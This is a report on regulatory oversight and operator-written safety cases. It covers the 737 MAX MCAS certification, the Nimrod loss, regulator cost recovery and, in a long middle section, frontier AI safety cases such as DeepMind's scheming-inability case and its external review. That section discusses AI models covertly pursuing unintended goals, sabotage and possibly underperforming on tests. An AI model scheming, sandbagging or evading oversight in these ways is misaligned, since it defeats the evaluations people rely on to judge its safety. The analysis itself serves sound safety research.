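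The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing's unit. It had delegated about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans at the start and added more during the project. Boeing did not update its certification plans, or some of the safety documents, to describe the wider use of MCAS. Some FAA employees knew about the system, but the information was scattered among many documents and several offices. The hazard analysis that reached the agency was a summary and came too late to influence the design.

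Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand the system. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the board about MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

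The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if its own specialists had been involved in certifying MCAS. This judgement was made with hindsight, but it is plausible. A reviewer who knew the basic design of MCAS could have found the flaw by asking what would happen if one sensor failed, whereas finding the flaw at San Onofre required redoing a difficult calculation.

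### Pressure on the people who signed

The House Transportation Committee reports that in 2016 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns inside the company about false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes. His colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and failed to investigate others thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

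Boeing's procedures made this kind of silence more likely. A unit member with a problem had to try to solve it within the unit first. Members could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. Braithwaite proposed almost the reverse, a duty to report.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey did not measure how many approved something they should have rejected, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But delegation depends on these employees speaking up, so it is a serious problem if nearly three in ten are afraid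 to. Interviews with unit members had also led the FAA to make a formal finding about undue pressure.

The House report, written by Democratic staff, accuses the FAA of regulatory capture. FAA officials had described several cases in which managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 per cent named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report them. Fear of speaking up existed at Boeing as well.

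The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical, concluding that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. After Boeing staff reminded pilots to use a particular switch quickly, one reacted in about four seconds, compared with about 16 seconds for a pilot in a separate test. The FAA disputed many of the committee's allegations, but a test of how quickly surprised pilots react has little value if someone has just told them what to do.

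The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the inspector general's conclusion that "much work remains". The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations.

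### Which failures came from delegation

Ending delegation would have prevented some of these failures but not others.

| Decision | Who made it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the safety assessment of MCAS was good enough | Boeing's unit, after the FAA handed over the task | No independent expert examined the stronger version |
| Whether to tell the FAA about an employee's concerns | Boeing's unit | The concerns stayed inside the company |
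| What pilots needed to know about MCAS | FAA | Boeing misled the agency, which did not find out |
| How fast pilots would react | Boeing, using FAA guidance for test flights | Neither had good evidence that ordinary pilots react so quickly |
| Whether the MAX should keep flying after the Lion Air crash | FAA | A second aircraft crashed |

Delegation explains why nobody outside Boeing properly checked the stronger version of MCAS, but not the training decision, which the FAA had kept for itself and made with poor information. It also doesn't explain the four-second assumption, since an FAA engineer applying the agency's guidance might well have approved the same argument. The FAA had written that guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure.

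The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash is the hardest to blame on anyone else, because by then the agency knew about MCAS and had full authority to ground the aircraft. Its staff estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency kept the aircraft in service while Boeing rewrote the software, because it expected pilots who had read an emergency notice to respond correctly.

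Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee took this as proof that the system was broken, since an aircraft that met the rules had crashed twice in five months. The international reviewers argued, more cautiously, that people who write regulations cannot foresee every way complicated systems will interact, so somebody also has to ask whether the whole aircraft is safe. A regulator that takes work back from a company and then checks it only against the rules may miss the same flaws.

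### The 2020 reform act and the door plug

Congress responded to what went wrong with MCAS by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer a manufacturer selects for its unit, and managers may not interfere with the unit's decisions. For critical systems on airliners, the FAA may not delegate the safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots.

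The act also set up a panel of experts to examine the units inside manufacturers. It began work in 2023 and reported in February 2024, about seven weeks after a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel was not investigating that accident. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed over 250 people and made 53 recommendations. Boeing had reorganised its unit to give ordinary managers less control over its members, but the panel found that the company could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. Some employees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them. The panel also found that senior managers described a stronger safety culture than other employees recognised.

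Unit members still faced pressure. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The fines equal about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 sales. The FAA's cap on MAX production after the accident cost Boeing much more and was probably a stronger reason to improve.

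### What the FAA took back and what it has returned

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft in November 2019, and for the 787 in February 2022 after repeated production defects. FAA inspectors then issued those certificates themselves, though the FAA never withdrew Boeing's whole authorisation.

FAA inspectors were responsible for the final certificate when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory in 2023. Four bolts that should have held its door plug in place were missing. The inspectors' independence from Boeing did not help them find the problem, because interior panels covered the spot. To catch the mistake, someone had to inspect the work before the panels went on, or notice that Boeing had no proper record of who had removed the plug.

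The agency had already tried to return some authority in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general criticised this plan because it lacked objective criteria and because the FAA based its 787 decision on only three inspections. The FAA made a more careful attempt from 29 September 2025, when it and Boeing began issuing certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reports that after eight months the two had produced "comparable production quality findings". Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

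Alternating weeks was a good idea, because it allowed the FAA to compare Boeing's inspectors with its own on aircraft from the same factories. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same hidden defects. Rare mistakes might not show up either. Suppose each side inspected 200 aircraft, and the FAA's inspectors missed a dangerous defect on an average of one aircraft in 500 while Boeing's missed one in 250. Boeing's inspectors would be twice as likely to miss a defect on any given aircraft, but there would still be a 30 per cent chance that neither side missed any. The FAA could have learned more by sending a second team to re-inspect random aircraft without knowing who had signed for them, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

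The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, so it doesn't show whether Boeing's unit can be trusted with a new design like MCAS. The FAA renewed the unit's general authorisation for three years in May 2025 and continues to audit the unit. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that in November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line.

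The 737 MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026, is the best example of the new approach to design. It is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, according to the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports that the act added requirements to document safety assessments and evaluate how pilots interact with the aircraft. Boeing also had to improve the angle-of-attack system, and it plans to fit the new version across the MAX family. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) notes that Boeing had unveiled the aircraft almost ten years earlier and had 1,555 unfilled orders for it. The act cannot fairly be blamed for the whole delay, because Boeing had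 many other technical and production problems in those years.

### Which safeguards the record supports

The record most strongly supports having the regulator review novel features itself. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS documents but then delegated it to Boeing, and the flaw was simple enough for the agency's specialists to have found. This safeguard would also require fairly little extra review, because most parts of a new airliner are not novel. However, it depends on who decides what counts as new, and Boeing had good commercial reasons to call MCAS a version of speed trim. The FAA should therefore make that decision itself. It should also reconsider whenever a company gives an automatic system more power over the controls, even if it has already delegated review of that system. To check whether this works, the agency could search a random sample of delegated files for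 features that Boeing should have flagged.

A Boeing employee recognised two of the main dangers years before the crashes, which is also good evidence for protected reporting lines. But a right to call the FAA does little for an engineer who expects a smaller pay rise afterwards. The 2024 panel's findings suggest that the FAA should review pay, transfers and dismissals in the unit, or that someone other than the engineers' managers should decide them. The number of complaints is a poor measure of success, because a year without any could mean that nobody felt pressure or that nobody dared to report it. The FAA could instead compare the later pay and promotions of members who refused to sign something with those of similar colleagues who never refused.

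The case for FAA approval of appointments is weaker. Approval can keep out unqualified people, but no inquiry blamed MCAS mainly on a lack of qualifications in Boeing's unit. Boeing also still controls an engineer's career after the appointment. Approval would offer more protection if Boeing also needed the FAA's consent to remove members.

Crashes, like offshore disasters, are so rare that a few safe years of the MAX 10 would be little evidence that any of these safeguards work. Even with a design flaw that caused one crash per million flights, 100 aircraft each making four flights a day would have about an 86 per cent chance of completing a year without a crash. The FAA would learn more, and sooner, by asking outside engineers to recheck a random sample of the unit's design approvals and publishing how many serious errors they found.

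## How reliable is a safety case written by the operator

The FAA relied on safety assessments that Boeing wrote, and the one for MCAS depended on a poorly supported guess about how quickly pilots would react. Commercial pressure is one reason to distrust an author, but even an honest author whose job is to write that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 is the best-documented example. It also weakens the argument for outside checks, because an independent adviser had approved the safety case.

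### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct, in a compartment with no automatic fire suppression. Manufacturers had created this danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting more equipment to it in about 1979, and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

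Regulations introduced in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

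QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified its role, and it sent a badly briefed employee to the most important meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

The Ministry of Defence's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. After signing off BAE's work, the team assessed the remaining hazards itself in the third phase and rated the fire hazard "tolerable". In November 2004 a hot duct had burst on another Nimrod, which should have made everyone look at the ducts again.

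Haddon-Cave attributed the sign-off to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. A long safe record is evidence, but part of that record predated the permanent refuelling equipment, and by the 2000s the aircraft were older and flying more demanding missions.

BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is a poor defence of the safety case. Most of the wreckage disappeared and the source of the fuel is a matter of probability, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. A competent author would have dealt with fuel pipes next to a very hot duct without knowing which pipe would leak.

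Nimrod is a complicated example of an operator assessing its own safety. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that the ministry had outsourced the case entirely. He had recommended bringing safety cases in-house and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role, which supports the argument that operators should write their own. But his review shows that the ministry's own team made the fatal misjudgement in the third phase, so writing a case in-house does not guarantee that anyone will think hard about it.

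### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Experts can be as prone to it as beginners, and may be better at explaining away awkward results. Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show how the system could be unsafe instead.

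Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military safety cases in general. He said consultants tended to give customers the answer they wanted, in documents long enough to justify the fee. He also endorsed a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, whose author admits that something does not work as intended but argues that this is acceptable because a redesign would cost too much. Another is the appeal of complicated diagrams. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree with the claim that the system is safe at the top, and a large tree can look convincing even if the arguments and evidence below that claim are weak.

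These problems also occurred outside the armed forces. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, which killed 31 people, a senior railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Defenders of safety cases reply that every decision to operate depends on some argument, and writing it down allows other people to attack it. Nimrod partly supports them, because BAE's reports left the fire hazard open and a careful reader could have discovered that the work was unfinished. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", and he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the system was safe. According to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation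 Authority, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

An experiment with students suggests that being assigned a side affects people's judgement, and that considering the weaknesses in their own case can reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had students negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Students on opposite sides read the same material, but their predictions of what a judge would award differed by about $22,000 on average. When the researchers explained the bias and had students list weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell below $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. The experiment tested students bargaining over a lawsuit, so it is only indirect evidence about how engineers assess the safety of a reactor.

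There is very little direct evidence of how reliable operators' safety cases are. Leveson observed that most papers on safety cases either gave opinions or explained how to write one, without testing whether they work. There still appears to be no large controlled trial comparing safety cases with another method of finding dangerous flaws. Britain's offshore regulator recorded the improvements that its questions produced in the 1990s, but it had no comparison group, and the improvements came from the regulator's reviews rather than from operators writing the safety cases.

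### Defeaters and confidence

Some safety engineers now use methods that require the author of a safety case to list its weaknesses. They use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. For the Festus chlorine plant, one defeater would be that the daily tests did not confirm that the emergency valves had closed. The author has to answer each defeater, change the plant or the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk.

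The people who write a safety case will not think of every defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend that AI developers also bring in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Unlike QinetiQ, these outsiders cannot do their job without reading the reports.

In the same paper, Barrett and colleagues examine how confident anyone can be in a safety case once its defeaters have been answered. They took a small part of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component, because 0.993^7 ≈ 0.952 if the components are independent. Even if they are not independent, the chance that at least one fails is at most 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 per cent. A full safety case is much longer,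 and with 70 independent components at 99.3 per cent each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 61 per cent. A second argument for the same claim would raise that confidence, but only if the two do not share a weakness, as the hose and the valves at Festus did.

Even a small chance that a safety case is wrong can matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose an operator calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and is 95 per cent confident in the calculation. Suppose also that the true chance is one in a thousand if the calculation is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 1 in 20,000. This is roughly 50 times the figure in the safety case, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

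Trustworthy numbers for such calculations are hard to find. Barrett and colleagues had several language models act as a panel of experts who give estimates and then revise them. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed earlier methods of calculating confidence in 2017. They found that supporters usually offered a single example with a plausible result, and they constructed other examples in which the methods gave implausible results. For now, confidence figures are more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first than for deciding whether to operate. Barrett and colleagues also found quantification difficult, but thought that attempting it could improve the safety case.

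### What AI developers have published

Frontier AI developers have started to publish safety arguments about their own models, though few are complete safety cases. Google DeepMind came closest in May 2025 with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al.), which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

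Anthropic has published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. OpenAI's September 2026 statement on documenting safety during training set out a general policy but did not assess a particular model.

| | What the developer claimed | Who reviewed it | What the developer could ignore |
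|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scheming case | Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming in internal use | An outside team, in a review published almost a year later | All of the team's findings |
| Anthropic's sabotage reports | The risk was very low but not negligible | METR, with Anthropic's cooperation | METR's objections and advice |
| OpenAI's statement | Documentation should come before further training; no claim that a particular run was safe | Outsiders had no full safety case to review | Its own policy, which it could rewrite |

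Anthropic's claim is easier to defend than DeepMind's because it allows for some risk, but it is also harder to prove wrong. If a model did commit serious sabotage, Anthropic could say that it had never ruled this out. Reports like these would be more informative if they included a range of probabilities and the results that would change the conclusion.

METR agreed with the main conclusion of Anthropic's pilot report while disputing parts of the argument. This is more useful than approval alone, because readers can see what an informed outsider doubted. But METR could not block a release, so its influence depended on Anthropic's willingness to listen and on how embarrassing it would be to ignore METR publicly.

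### The outside review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed outside review of an AI safety case so far. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used what DeepMind had published and had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end.

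The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then examined its scope and logic, made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails.

DeepMind's argument has two main steps. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as good as a top human at acting unnoticed and have a basic understanding of its own situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out the argument clearly, admitting some of its weaknesses and releasing the tests, but they found serious gaps in both steps.

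The first step depends on the assumption that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model to an employee. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody needed to hide anything in either case, because a single change got past ordinary controls.

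CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths, and Knight lost less than $500 million. Both accidents are relevant to DeepMind's safety case even though it was about scheming, because its diagram includes the broader claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. If an accidental mistake can pass ordinary controls, a deliberate one might too.

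The second step depends on what a failed test shows. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. The reviewers declined to give figures because they thought the necessary estimates too subjective, but invented ones can illustrate the problem. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it still fails half the time because the tests are narrow. Someone who started at 50 per cent confidence that the model lacks the ability should be only about 66 per cent confident after it fails (0.95 ÷ 1.45). A failed test also means little if the model was not trying, and DeepMind had not ruled this out.

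Testing alone could not show that a system is safe enough if the standard were as strict as in aviation. The reviewers note that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this for each hour of use, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers in other industries therefore combine tests with evidence about the system's design and how it was built and maintained.

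The safety case also had several more basic gaps. DeepMind did not define severe harm or say whether its claim covered only the model or also the tools and software around it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case was also supposed to hold for immediate successors within four months. But it depended on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind was trying to improve some of them, including planning and awareness of context, because they make a model more useful.

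These omissions would be unacceptable in a safety case used to justify a release. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the paper that way or published it only as research, and they deliberately applied the stricter standard. DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The fairest conclusion is that the paper was good research but failed as a deployment safety case, and that DeepMind should have told readers which it was.

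The review is also weaker evidence for the reviewers' method than for outside review itself. Robin Bloomfield, who advised on the method, helped invent the framework they used, and no comparison team worked without it. The reviewers report that their first unstructured reading revealed many of the problems, especially to the more experienced members. A few experts might therefore have found many of the important problems in a week, though they would probably have missed some details of the evidence.

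Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a developer state which decision a safety case supports, describe the exact system and its users, and specify what would make the case expire. The developer should also give reviewers a log of known hazards and an estimate of the remaining risk. Trusted reviewers should be able to run the tests themselves and see confidential evidence. Reviewers should identify the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list, because people who have seen a list find it harder to think of what is missing.

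One proposal is to name the company as the author of the safety case, instead of individual employees, so that criticism feels less personal. This may encourage franker reviews, but it could also let everybody avoid responsibility. It would be better for the company to sign the whole case and for a named employee to answer for each important claim.

### Whether AI safety cases have drifted

Feakins and colleagues think the problem goes beyond one company. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases but left out much of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI researchers often wait until a model exists, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found no sufficiently serious problems. Some have also proposed separate safety cases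 for stages such as pretraining, which could hide problems caused by interactions between stages.

This criticism fits DeepMind's case well, since nearly all of its evidence came from tests of a finished model. In its statement, OpenAI partly addresses the criticism by asking for documentation during training. But documentation helps only if somebody is prepared to change or stop the training because of it.

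Feakins and colleagues also argue that if AI developers abandon the techniques of older industries, they can no longer cite those industries' success as a reason to use safety cases. The argument is logical, but it assumes that the techniques caused the success, which nobody has shown convincingly. The Nimrod's safety case came from an established industry with regulations, an experienced manufacturer and an independent adviser. AI developers have good reason to copy early hazard identification, which is sensible in itself, but weaker reason to copy every rule about notation.

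Their objection to a proposal for reviewing "risk cases" alongside AI safety cases is less persuasive. They object partly because the Ministry of Defence had rejected risk cases, but the MAA presentation records only that the government refused to rename safety cases. A risk case, meaning a second document arguing that the system is dangerous, would be close to what Leveson wanted, and the counter-cases against DeepMind's argument show that outsiders can write one.

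### Testing authors and reviewers

The main disagreement is whether authors miss flaws because of who employs them or because of what they have been told to do. If their instructions cause most of the bias, a developer could fix much of it cheaply by telling its own engineers to attack the safety case, but if employment causes it, the developer would need outsiders. The Nimrod case suggests that reviewers need a clear duty to look for faults, even when they have an outside employer and the title of adviser.

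Researchers could test how reviewers' employers and instructions affect the flaws they find by giving the same safety cases to four groups. Two groups would be company engineers, one told to confirm the argument and the other to refute it. The other two would be outside engineers given the same two instructions. Everyone would have equal time and the same documents, with the authors' names removed. A separate panel would then judge which reported flaws were real and serious, without knowing who had found them. Some of the cases should have flaws that came to light only later and that the reviewers do not already know about. A second round could give the outside engineers less information, to measure how many more flaws they miss when their access is restricted.

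Tracking a developer's claims over time would be a cheaper way to check its reliability. The developer could attach a probability and an expiry date to each claim, such as that its next model will still fail a certain test. If it published 200 claims at 95 per cent confidence, and that confidence was accurate, about ten should turn out false. If the claims were independent, the chance of 20 or more being false would be about 0.3 per cent, so that many would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Outsiders would have to choose which claims to count, since a developer could otherwise improve its score with easy ones.

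Most claims about catastrophes cannot be scored this way, because a dangerous system may go years without causing one. But many of the smaller claims that support them can. DeepMind has released the tests behind its safety case on scheming, so outsiders with suitable access can run them on later Gemini models and check whether the claim held for the four months that DeepMind expected.

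## Cost recovery: how charging the industry works and the case for it

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took roughly 78 working days. A review of that size would cost about $210,000 at the hourly rate of $337 in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A regulator that does such work for every operator needs a steady income. Cost recovery provides that income by charging the industry, usually through a mix of hourly charges, application fees and levies.

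### Why the industry should pay

Inspectors visit a chlorine plant because chlorine is dangerous. If taxpayers fund the visits, people who never buy chlorine help pay for making it safely, and chlorine sells for less than its full cost to society. Charging the plant corrects this, and can also make a badly run plant more expensive to own than a well-run one. According to the *Regulatory Futures Review*, England's Environment Agency multiplied some of its annual fees by 0.95 for the best performers and by 3 for the worst, so a £10,000 fee would become £9,500 or £30,000. The incentive is weaker for a company that can pass the fee on to its customers, as many electricity companies can, but the fee is then still paid by people who use the product.

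Charging also lets a regulator's income grow with its workload. Suppose ten companies apply to build reactors in the same year, and each application needs 5,000 hours of review. A tax-funded regulator would have to ask for more money in the next budget or make the companies wait. A regulator that charges £300 an hour would collect £15 million from the applications, enough to employ about 33 specialists for a year, including overheads.

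A regulator that charges the industry does not have to compete with hospitals and schools for money either. Voters notice when a hospital ward closes, but hardly anybody notices a missing inspection until there is an accident. Marette (2007), in *The Financing of Safety Controls*, cites an American programme in which 50 inspectors monitored 15,500 sites with hazardous chemicals, or 310 sites each. Marette also estimates that a fee to cover the extra inspectors France needed for its most dangerous plants would have taken less than 1 per cent of the annual profits of companies with many such plants. Large companies therefore have little reason to say they cannot afford inspections, though the estimate does not cover companies with one small plant.

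In Marette's economic model, the best way to fund safety inspections depends on whether new firms can enter the market. Firms decide whether to spend money on a safe plant, and the regulator inspects firms and fines those that cheat. If the number of firms is fixed, each makes a profit that it could lose to a fine. Random inspections are then enough to deter cheating, and a mixture of fees and taxes is often the best way to fund them. If new firms can enter freely, competition removes the profits, so firms have no profit to lose to a fine. The regulator then has to inspect every firm and should charge the industry the full cost. The model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether a plant is safe, which is not true of a complicated safety case. It is more useful for showing this dependence on the market than for setting a particular fee.

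The *Regulatory Futures Review* argues that undercharging for government inspection discourages companies from checking themselves. Britain's Food Standards Agency allowed poultry plants to employ their own meat inspectors, but few did. A plant had to pay the full cost of its own inspector but only about half the cost of a government one. If a government inspector costs £40 an hour and the plant's own inspector costs £30, the plant saves £10 an hour by choosing the government inspector at half price, even though society pays £10 more. The review concluded that regulators should normally recover their full costs wherever companies could check themselves, and should reduce the fee for companies that do.

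Britain was a long way from this in 2017. The 45 regulators in the review's figures spent £2.54 billion a year, of which £1.37 billion came from government grants. The reasons were often historical. For example, the medicines regulator charged companies for all its work on medicines but relied mainly on the Department of Health to fund its work on medical devices. The reviewers thought that wider charging could save the Treasury at least £500 million a year. This would mostly move the cost from taxpayers to companies, so it should not count as an efficiency gain.

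### How to calculate a bill

Most schemes that combine an hourly charge with a levy follow the same formula:

**An operator's bill = (hours spent on it × hourly rate) + its share of the remaining budget**

The remaining budget is the shared cost that the hourly charges do not cover.

Suppose a regulator has a budget of £30 million and bills 40,000 hours at £300 each. The hourly charges bring in £12 million, which leaves £18 million to divide among three operators.

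| Operator | Share of the remaining budget | Levy | Levy if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | £9 million | – |
| B | 30% | £5.4 million | £10.8 million |
| C | 20% | £3.6 million | £7.2 million |

If A accounted for 15,000 of the hours, it would pay £4.5 million for them and £13.5 million in total. If A then closes and the shared cost stays the same, B and C have to pay twice as much of it, although nothing about their own plants has changed. The increase could be larger because the regulator also loses A's hourly payments. If it keeps all its staff and cannot bill those 15,000 hours to anyone else, the shared cost rises to £22.5 million, of which B would owe £13.5 million and C £9 million.

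An hourly charge matches the cost of the work most closely, but the operator cannot know in advance how many questions the regulator will ask. A levy is easier to predict, but a careful operator may pay for time inspectors spend on a careless one. Many regulators also charge a flat application fee for routine work. The NRC calculates its flat fees by multiplying its hourly rate by the average time similar applications took over five years, so a company with an unusually good application subsidises one with a poor application.

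Charging for investigations is risky because a regulator depends on companies to report their own problems. The Drinking Water Inspectorate bills English and Welsh water companies for the cost of investigating incidents that they must report by law. The medicines regulator decided against such charges because they could discourage reporting. Australia's offshore regulator has made a sensible compromise by charging separately only for the part of an investigation's cost above A$30,000, so a platform operator can report a minor leak without expecting a bill for it.

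### How the law limits the charges

An operator cannot buy acceptance of its safety case from a cheaper regulator, so the law has to limit what the regulator charges. The usual rule is that the regulator may recover its costs but not make a profit. Australian policy is stricter in principle. A draft *Cost recovery implementation statement* from OIR, the country's offshore wind regulator, refers to recovering some or all of an activity's "minimum efficient costs", so an agency should not charge for waste.

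Fines usually go to the treasury instead of the regulator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive handed over £37 million in fines in 2015–16. If it had kept the money, companies could have suspected its inspectors of looking for violations in order to fund their own salaries. But applying the same kind of rule to fees can discourage useful work. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, would have had to give the treasury any fees from auditing companies, so it had little reason to charge for audits or make them a priority.

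It is harder to decide who should pay for catching companies that operate illegally. Treasury rules normally stopped the Environment Agency from charging licensed waste companies for this work, because those companies had not caused the need for it. The *Regulatory Futures Review* recommended allowing such charges because honest companies benefit when the agency shuts down competitors that ignore the rules. Waste companies had reportedly said they would be willing to pay.

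The reviewers also considered whether a regulator that can charge its full costs will become wasteful. They expected competition from other certifiers and consultation on fees to keep costs down. Competition may work for farm inspections, which another body can do, but not for a safety case that only the regulator can accept. Consultation also does little to limit costs if companies cannot tell how many hours a review should take.

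### The American nuclear fees

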